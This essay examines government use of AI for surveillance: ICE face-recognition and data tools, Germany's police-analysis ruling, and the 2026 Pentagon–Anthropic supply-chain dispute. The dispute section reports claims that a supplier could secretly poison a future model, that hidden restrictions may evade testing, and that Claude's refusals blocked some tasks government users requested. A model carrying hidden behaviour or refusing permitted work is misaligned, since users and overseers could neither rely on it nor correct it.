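ICE also combines records that used to be kept in separate systems. Kimery (2026), in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*, reported that ICE was linking the records of its criminal investigators, its deportation officers and other agencies, and already used 12 AI applications. Much of ICE's software comes from Palantir, an American data company. One Palantir tool, ELITE, shows agents a map of people they might deport and scores how likely each address is to be current.

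The agencies have a reasonable case for some of these uses. Under federal law, immigration officers don't need a warrant to question anyone they believe to be a foreigner about their right to be in the country. People may lie or carry no papers, and a correct face match could settle the matter in seconds. ICE has also signed a contract worth up to $9.2 million with Clearview AI, which claims to hold more than 70 billion photographs, many copied from social media. ICE said the purpose was to identify victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases, and people who assault officers. The dispute is mostly about who else the agencies identify with such tools.

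### From the border to the street

CBP has long compared travellers' faces at airports and land crossings with photographs the government already holds. In June 2025, leaked emails revealed that ICE agents had a face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, on their phones. An agent points the camera at someone, and the app searches government records for a match. Its databases contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents could now use photographs people had provided for travel to identify them on a street in Chicago.

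The rules allowed agents to scan citizens from early on. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quotes an official document that permits use of the app "regardless of citizenship or immigration status". Biometric Update reports that the government keeps a record of every encounter for 15 years, even when the app finds no match. If an agent scans a bystander at a demonstration, the government will therefore have a record of their presence for 15 years.

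ICE had already used the app 100,000 times in the field by February 2026, according to a WIRED investigation summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Bloomberg News reported the same month that agents were using it on American protesters as well as suspected migrants. In May, *ICE is spending millions of dollars on iris scanners* (Anderson, 2026) described ICE's expansion from scanning faces to scanning irises. In June, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) revealed that ICE meant to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies an app that checks immigration status by face. Local police could then check immigration status during stops made for other reasons, such as traffic violations.

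No new law on face recognition preceded these steps. An ACLU lawyer quoted by Biometric Update argued in July 2025 that Congress had never authorised DHS to use the technology this way. The law on questioning suspected foreigners does not mention face recognition, and offers little support for scanning people the agent has no reason to think are foreign. Until a court decides this, most street scans should be classed as disputed use rather than proven abuse.

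The digital rights group EFF cites a reported case in which ICE relied on a biometric match and wrongly decided that an American citizen could be deported. WIRED found that the app cannot verify who someone is. The figure of 100,000 uses does not show how many people were citizens, how many matches were wrong or how many scans led to an arrest.

American agencies normally publish a privacy impact assessment when they introduce a system that collects personal data. According to a coalition letter from the privacy group EPIC (2025), ICE never completed one for the Mobile Fortify app, even though an initial official review had found that the app required it. ICE relied instead on a 2019 assessment of an older database, and that assessment covered only the biometrics of people ICE already knew. WIRED reported that DHS approved the app after dismantling its own central privacy reviews and removing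 department-wide limits on face recognition.

CSIS's *The Cybersecurity Risk at the Heart of Federal Immigration Enforcement* traces the change to an early 2025 executive order on vetting foreigners, which ICE put ahead of privacy paperwork. But DHS's record was already poor. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) cites an inspector general's finding that the department initially left 66 uses of AI, including ICE's face recognition, out of a mandatory report. In February 2026 the inspector general, Cuffari (2026), told senators that a new audit would address many of their privacy questions. That audit could only review a tool that agents had already been using for at least eight months.

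### Observers in Maine

The best evidence of how agencies treat government critics comes from a lawsuit in Maine. In January 2026 Colleen Fagan, a social worker, was watching an immigration operation in Portland when agents scanned her face and appeared to record her number plate. OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026) reports that Fagan filmed an agent explaining, "we have a nice little database". He added that she was now considered a domestic terrorist.

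DHS replied that it kept no database of protesters and that neither Fagan nor Elinor Hilton, another observer, was in one, although their photographs still existed. In March a federal judge refused to issue an emergency order. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026) reports that the judge had seen no evidence of such a database and that ICE had disavowed the agents' conduct.

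The plaintiffs' lawyers then questioned agents under oath and gave their account in Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026). An agent had phoned a third observer, Carlyn Williams, to warn that she could end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist. He had also created a record about her in an investigative database, and the lawyers say border officers later detained Williams and her spouse because of it. A DHS witness testified that agents may lead observers to the observers' own homes, and that threatening to label someone a domestic terrorist could be an appropriate technique.

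These are one side's claims, although they rest on government records and testimony. The judge had not ruled on the motion by late November. The lawyers could question agents from only two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine, so the case cannot show how common the practice was.

If the account is right, both sides' earlier statements about a database may have missed the main risk. An agent can put a critic in an ordinary case file, so ICE would not need a special list of protesters. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes how such records can reach CBP's screening system. An officer hundreds of miles away can then detain someone because of one agent's label, without knowing how it got there. This doesn't require advanced AI, but linking more systems would spread the label further.

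DHS has also matched government data to find people who may have voted unlawfully. In June 2026 a judge blocked the use of a revamped citizenship database to check voters because it could remove eligible people from the rolls, according to Associated Press' *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026). In August DHS told its citizenship agency to produce lists of suspects for ICE investigators to question. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026) notes that investigators were to prioritise cases involving non-citizens or recently naturalised citizens, and to focus on nine states.

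Preventing unlawful voting is a legitimate aim, but a visit from an immigration agent could also frighten lawful voters. The judge granted a temporary ban on 21 October, less than two weeks before the midterm elections. The ban came much faster than the courts' final decision on troops in Los Angeles. It depended partly on a whistleblower's documents, which two senators had published in September.

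### Police data analysis in Germany

Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham, Palantir's analysis program, which its police adapted and named hessenDATA. It searches across police databases that officers previously had to consult one by one. It also searches data from telephone surveillance and data that police have extracted from phones, according to *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse* by GFF, a civil liberties group that helped bring the case against the software.

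The broadcaster DW reported that about 2,000 officers in Hesse had access to the software in 2023 and used it thousands of times a year. Hesse's government argued that terrorists and organised criminals leave too much data, in too many formats, for conventional searches. A state official told the court that police arrested a man suspected of blowing up cash machines after the software showed that a certain car had been near several of the crime scenes. The software plausibly helped in this case, but one case does not show how often it helps police solve crimes they would otherwise have missed.

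The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that the judges considered automated analysis suitable for preventing serious crime, and necessary because less intrusive methods would not work as well. They nevertheless ruled on 16 February 2023 that the relevant powers in both states were unconstitutional.

The judges' central point was that analysing data intrudes on people's rights separately from collecting it, because analysis can produce new knowledge. The two laws barely limited which data the police could include or which methods they could use. The laws would have allowed self-learning systems, open-ended searches for statistical anomalies and predictions of how dangerous someone is. Police could have built a full profile of a person "with just one click", and witnesses or victims could have become suspects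 because their names were in the files. Such unlimited analysis was not yet technically possible, but the judges assessed what the laws allowed. A state therefore cannot defend a sweeping power by citing the limits of its current software.

The court tied the conditions for using the software to how intrusive the law lets it be:

| What the law permits | What the police need before using it |
|---|---|
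| Almost any data and any method | Specific signs of a danger to life, limb, liberty or something equally weighty |
| Less intrusive analysis | Specific signs of a danger to an interest of considerable weight, or weaker signs if the interest is especially weighty |
| Only what officers could realistically find by hand, more slowly, or only the location of dangerous places | A use that fits the rules on the purpose for which the data was collected |

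The judges voided Hamburg's power before the police there had used it. Hesse could keep using its system until the end of September 2023 under temporary conditions. Officers had to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the security of the state. They had to justify each use in writing and leave out data from the most intrusive surveillance, such as phone tapping and undercover work. The ruling concerned the wording of the laws, and the judges did not find that any officer had used the software against political opponents.

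Hesse amended its law in June 2023, and a wave of new federal and state legislation followed, according to *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026). Bäuerle notes that in nearly three dozen earlier rulings on security agencies' data powers, the court had also asked for improvements instead of banning the method outright. Draft laws would extend automated analysis to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) argues that these drafts do not stop officers from searching everyone's data to find a few suspects.

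The ruling was meant to limit the software, but it also helped it spread because the court explained what an acceptable law would contain. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislatures make so little use of the limits the court described, especially on which data to include.

Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, makes the more basic objection that the police merge the data of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before anyone runs a search. He considers the laws unconstitutional for that reason alone, because they set no time limit on storage and no threshold for including someone. Two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints, including one by the law professor Tobias Singelnstein against Hesse's amended law.

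German police still needed a published law that citizens could challenge, whereas ICE needed no such law for Mobile Fortify. But legislators may know too little about the software to supervise its use once the law is in force. Nicklas (2026) warns in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that this lack of knowledge could make ministers' responsibility to parliament meaningless.

### Centralised and fragmented systems

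Sania and colleagues' comparison of six AI systems helps to show which features of these two cases recur elsewhere. They chose systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or information control under a range of political regimes, and required credible evidence that each system used machine learning or other advanced statistics. Besides the American, British and Chinese systems, they studied a welfare fraud detector in Amsterdam, the Israeli army's targeting system Lavender, and Sfera, the face-recognition payment system on the Moscow metro.

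They found six kinds of feature that enable authoritarian practices: overreliance on automation, the merging of large datasets, the repurposing of civil or military systems, gaps in regulation, users who ignore the rules, and harm to protected groups. Sfera is the clearest example of repurposing. The authorities introduced it as a convenient way to pay fares, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Mobile Fortify similarly moved from travel to policing, though under a government that still has to answer to courts.

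Two of the systems had "symbolic safeguards", which nobody properly enforced. Flock Safety, an American company, sells number-plate cameras to police forces, businesses and neighbourhood associations in more than 6,000 cities. Police officers must enter a reason when they search the network, but many enter one too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper. Israel's army says analysts check Lavender's targets against international law, but journalists reported that some spent only 20 seconds confirming the target was male.

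Amsterdam's system was the only one of the six that officials formally shut down. Tests had shown that it performed worse than the existing process and was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants. Because it was a welfare system, officials could not invoke secrecy and had little to fear from switching it off. Little public information exists about how four of the six systems were tested. Sania and colleagues left the study of features that might prevent abuse to later research, so their work cannot show which safeguards are effective.

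The finding on Flock complicates the case for dividing capabilities. The network ought to be hard for a president to take over because nobody controls all of it, but this also leaves nobody clearly responsible for it. The company cannot detect when a user abuses the system, private owners get no legal training, and federal agents can avoid state restrictions through informal arrangements with people who have access.

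A federal agent who wants an improper search needs only one police department to agree to run it, like a leader who can choose whichever AI model agrees. If each of 100 departments independently has a 5 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 99.4 percent. Flock's customers have no reason to resist one another, unlike the rival forces in counterbalancing, and most would never learn of the search.

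A legislature could keep the ownership of such cameras divided and still make one public body answerable for the network, with power to read every search log and cut off users who break the rules. A department that wanted to search another's data would need the owner's consent each time, so the owner would at least know about the search. This would slow down urgent cases, such as finding a kidnapper's car, so the law would need an exception for them, and someone would have to review those searches afterwards.

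## The 2026 dispute over supplier limits in military contracts

The value of supplier limits became clearer in 2026, when the Pentagon told Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, to drop its last two limits on military use and the company refused.

### From contract to blacklist

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Military and intelligence staff were already using Claude Gov, a version made for national security work, under looser terms than ordinary customers had. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these two limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could neither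 enforce them technically nor see how the military used the model. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for an all-lawful-uses clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but not those two. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, kept exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

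Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If he refused, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and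 forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

### Two laws and two rulings

Both laws let the Pentagon keep compromised technology out of sensitive systems. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit appeals court can review a designation under the 2018 law.

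| | 2010 law (Section 3252) | 2018 law (Supply Chain Security Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

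In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth never explained why milder measures would not work. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

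Michael warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model already running on military systems, and the government did not contest that evidence. Government lawyers then argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same through an update, and that the Pentagon tests each version of Claude and decides when to install it.

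Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. Her evidence included Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and a memo in which Michael counted the company's dealings with the press against it. She blocked Trump's ban. She also blocked Hegseth's order to contractors, which government lawyers conceded had no statutory basis. But she stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

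Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law is broader. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

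The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users requested, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). These refusals are better evidence of an operational risk than the fear of sabotage, though the incident discussed in Lin's ruling was mild. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

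The majority rejected the constitutional claims too. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It also found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later challenged the decision and Hegseth stood by it.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In the 2018 law, "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit. On her reading, the law does not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when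 Congress's words describe different threats.

The rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagree about the government's motive. The majority's view fits the meeting of 24 February, where Hegseth tied his threat to a contract term. Lin's view better explains the orders that followed, which went far beyond removing a model from military systems and explicitly attacked the company's ideology.

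On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, and the appeals court there paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

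For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The Pentagon first appeals to democracy, arguing that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected the head of Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In a statement from the institute, its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

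The Pentagon also makes the practical argument that an officer cannot stop mid-operation to ask how a supplier interprets its contract. Michael told the court that, in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Katsas raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

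A supplier might also build in restrictions that tests do not reveal. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument in May. But this risk applies to every company that trains such models, and government lawyers conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its rivals'. The risk is a better reason to test models thoroughly and keep a second supplier ready than to single out the company that stated its restrictions openly.

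Anthropic mainly answers that existing law does not prevent mass surveillance with AI. Amodei wrote to Michael that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways the law did not foresee. One gap in the law lets the government buy location and browsing records without a warrant, and AI widens that gap by making the records cheaper to analyze.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Taken at face value, this means Anthropic's surveillance limit would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do. But the Pentagon's definition of mass surveillance leaves out purchased data, so the two sides could mean different things by the phrase.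 Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide which meaning applied.

Anthropic also said it was describing the limits of its product. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and feared that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A manufacturer that expects its product to fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task. This argument is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance, because the greater danger in surveillance is that Claude would be effective.

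Some of the dispute arises because people use "veto" for several different powers. Anthropic could not stop Claude during an operation. It could complain of a breach if it learned of one, refuse to renew the contract, or withhold new versions. Lin and Thayer, who disagree about much else, both accept that a company may decline to sell to the government. But that freedom is limited if a president can use the Defense Production Act to compel a supplier, as Hegseth threatened.

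A narrow limit that both sides agree on in advance is easier to defend than a supplier's right to approve individual missions. Voters and legislators can read the limit and object to it, and commanders can plan around it. If a company decides case by case, as in the telephone call Michael described, it takes over judgements that belong to elected leaders. Forethought's concern that executives of AI companies might seize power is another reason to limit this discretion.

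### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI accepted an all-lawful-uses clause and added its own restrictions. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a former CIA lawyer who did some informal consulting on the dispute argues that most of these restrictions only restate existing law.

| Clause | What it adds to the law | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes | Nothing | Anything not clearly illegal |
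| The AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Very little | Weapons for which no rule requires it; the Pentagon can also change its own policy |
| The AI will not take over other high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Very little | Decisions for which no rule requires approval |
| Intelligence work will comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other listed authorities | Nothing | Whatever those authorities allow |
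| No "unconstrained" monitoring of US persons' private information | Unclear | Monitoring under some constraint, however loose |
| No domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit | Nothing | Deployments under the Insurrection Act |
| Amendment: no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals | Possibly something | Unintended collection, and everyone else in the country |
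| Amendment: no deliberate tracking of them with commercially acquired data | A limit on a practice that agencies consider lawful | The same gaps |

The lawyer argues that a promise to act lawfully forbids only what is clearly illegal. National security law has few decided cases, so government lawyers can usually find an argument for what they want to do. If the Pentagon used AI to build a profile of every undocumented immigrant from commercial databases and drone footage, its lawyers could argue that the Fourth Amendment does not protect those people. Even if they were wrong, the Pentagon would not clearly have broken the contract.

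Citing several laws in the contract also lets an agency pick the most convenient route. According to the lawyer, the Pentagon's intelligence units other than the NSA handle information under rules that judges do not review, instead of the normal FISA procedures. The Pentagon could therefore give the AI system to Army intelligence and avoid much of the judicial scrutiny that the contract seems to promise.

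The phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" adds only a small number of people born in American Samoa to the usual group of US persons, so it leaves out undocumented immigrants, foreign students and tourists. The lawyer suspects that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of monitoring undocumented immigrants, which the wording would allow. Anthropic's limit also mentioned only Americans. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, Irion (2026) objects that neither company's terms protect people in other countries.

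The lawyer is persuasive about the original terms but gives the amendment too little credit. The amendment's promise not to track Americans with purchased data goes beyond the law as agencies read it. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" exclude Americans' messages and records that a search for foreigners brings in. The amendment also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a Pentagon lawyer could cite to argue that it forbids nothing lawful.

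OpenAI defended the deal partly by citing safeguards beyond the contract's wording. It said it shared the aim of preventing mass domestic surveillance and AI-directed autonomous weapons, and that it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and have security-cleared staff involved. It also said the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes could not loosen it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. He added that the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a further change to the contract.

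If OpenAI can see what the military asks its models to do, and block some of it, its arrangement is stronger in practice than Anthropic's written limits were. Altman's assurance about intelligence agencies would also close the Army intelligence route, if it covers such units and the Pentagon keeps to it. The quoted text gives less support to the claim about later changes in the law. The contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but elsewhere refers to "applicable" law and directives, which the government can change.

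In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was not neutral, because his company had just lost its place at the Pentagon to OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check either side's account, because no independent party reports on how the safeguards work in classified use.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also creates a problem for OpenAI, because a company that controls its own safety software shapes what its model will do. If that software blocked something the Pentagon considered necessary, the company could receive the same label under Katsas's definition, even if its intentions were good.

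The former CIA lawyer would prefer procedural limits. The supplier would review each new kind of use and could withdraw its product from bad ones, and people would have a meaningful role in decisions about weapons. Such terms would be harder to evade than a list of statutes, but they would give the supplier more of the discretion that the Pentagon objects to.

### Microsoft and Israeli intelligence

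Microsoft has withdrawn services from a military customer. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was using the company's Azure cloud to store and analyse recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The calls came from Gaza and the West Bank, so this was not surveillance of Israel's own citizens, but it tested the same kind of supplier limit.

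In May 2025 Microsoft had said it found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report it began a new review, and on 25 September it announced it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data.

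Microsoft could cut off its service because it ran the service itself, whereas Anthropic could not reach the copies of Claude on military systems. Israel's government also had much less power over Microsoft than the American government had over Anthropic. Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military and faced nothing like a federal blacklist.

The withdrawal did not end the surveillance. *The Guardian* reported that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft enforced its terms only after journalists told it what to look for, and by then the unit had had weeks to move its data.

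### What a contract can achieve

Contract limits can cause delays, which could matter if a leader wanted a surveillance system before an election. Anthropic resisted the all-lawful-uses clause for about five months, and the Pentagon then gave itself six more to replace Claude. But OpenAI's announcement on the day of the deadline suggests that such delays may be short once suppliers are ready to compete for the work.

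Supplier limits can also make a disagreement public, which may be their most useful effect. The Pentagon's emails, its shifting reasons and the limits of Anthropic's access became public because the company sued. Criticism of OpenAI's first terms led it to add the clause on commercial data. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities. None of this would have happened if Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's clause, or if the Pentagon had bought the same capability from a company with no objections.

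Withdrawing from a contract lets a company and its staff avoid taking part in something they consider wrong, but it deprives the government of a capability only if nobody else sells an adequate substitute. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Amodei's concerns.

Refusal has also become more expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, had Lin not blocked them, would have cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping the company's products altogether. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors with more uncertainty. Companies that negotiate with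 the Pentagon in the future will know about these consequences, and many would probably give way earlier.

If the same limit applied to every supplier, none could gain an advantage by accepting whatever terms the government wants. Only a legislature can impose such a limit, and the dispute has prompted several bills. Without such a law, a supplier's influence depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives. In April 2026, weeks after the blacklisting, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and press reports said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. A company has this bargaining power only while its rivals are behind, and a wide lead by one AI company is also a condition for Forethought's worst scenarios.

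## What AI laws and bills say about domestic use

A legislature can bind every supplier at once, but Europe's AI law, the broadest so far, leaves out most military and intelligence work.

### What the European rules leave out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act does cover the police, and its rules include limits on live face recognition in public places. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. A government that wants to avoid the rules therefore has a reason to keep the work inside an intelligence service.

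The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. For European governments, that condition mostly repeats duties they already have.

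Domestic use covered by the exclusions can still be illegal under other laws. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, limited automated police analysis before the AI Act existed. A European agency that profiled protesters would still have to comply with its country's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, but it would avoid the AI Act's more specific duties, such as testing a high-risk system and documenting how it works before anyone uses it.

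### American rules that an administration can rewrite

Most American rules on military AI are executive policy. The best known is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive concerns weapons, so it doesn't cover surveillance databases, and the Pentagon can change it without congressional approval.

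The framework that the Biden administration issued alongside its October 2024 memorandum on national security AI addressed the problem more directly. It barred national security agencies from using AI to profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights. It also restricted using AI to infer people's emotions, or to infer their religion or politics from biometric data.

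It is unclear whether agencies still follow the framework. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum, and ordered a review of everything officials had done under it. The trade publication MeriTalk wrote in June 2026 that some of the same prohibitions were still part of Pentagon policy. Even if they are, outsiders would struggle to enforce them. In testimony that month, Guariglia said that secrecy prevents plaintiffs from challenging the surveillance uses of these systems in court.

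### The bills of 2026

Democratic senators introduced several bills after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. In June, Kirsten Gillibrand followed with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* and Adam Schiff with the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defence spending and armed services panels, introduced their own bill on the same day as Schiff. A one-page summary from Coons' office, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), sets out the main terms of the Coons-Reed bill, and *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), from the bill-tracking service PRIA, adds some detail.

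All four bills regulate the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA and the armed forces' intelligence units but not the FBI, the CIA or the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

| | Slotkin | Coons and Reed | Schiff | Gillibrand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon may not do with AI | Monitor, track, profile or target people without an "individualized, articulable legal basis" | Monitor, track, profile or target people without a warrant | Track or infer anyone's location without an individual court order; profile people solely for exercising their rights | Use personal information to identify people across datasets, track them, map their contacts, score them, keep files on them or single them out for attention |
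| Who is protected | Individuals and groups in the United States | Individuals and groups reasonably believed to be in the United States | Any individual in the United States, for location; US persons, for data purchases | US persons in the United States; everyone, against uses based solely on exercising their rights |
| Purchased data | Covered, whatever its origin | The sponsors' summary does not mention it | Covered by name | Covered by the main ban, with a second ban on using it mainly to get around other legal protections |
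| Exceptions and waivers | None for surveillance; the waiver is for autonomous weapons | Part of the ban applies "except as permitted by law", according to PRIA | Where the Constitution or federal law requires the tracking | Cyber defence, specific threats to the department, and consent |
| Oversight | None specific to surveillance | Privacy assessments for higher-risk systems; annual reports to Congress until 2037 | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Written approval by a senior official, logs, and notice to Congress |

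Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam also wrote a bill, and Kelly got a provision into the Senate's defence bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the provision as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. The provision would not restrict a database of protesters.

The restrictions in Slotkin's, Schiff's and Gillibrand's bills can apply to a single person, although politicians usually describe these clauses as bans on "mass surveillance". Because the restrictions have no "mass" threshold, they avoid the argument over definitions in the Anthropic dispute.

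Slotkin and Schiff also tried to ensure that the Pentagon could not loosen the rules by editing its own policies. Slotkin's bill cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and Schiff's refers to the department's AI principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so a later, weaker version of either policy would not change what either bill requires.

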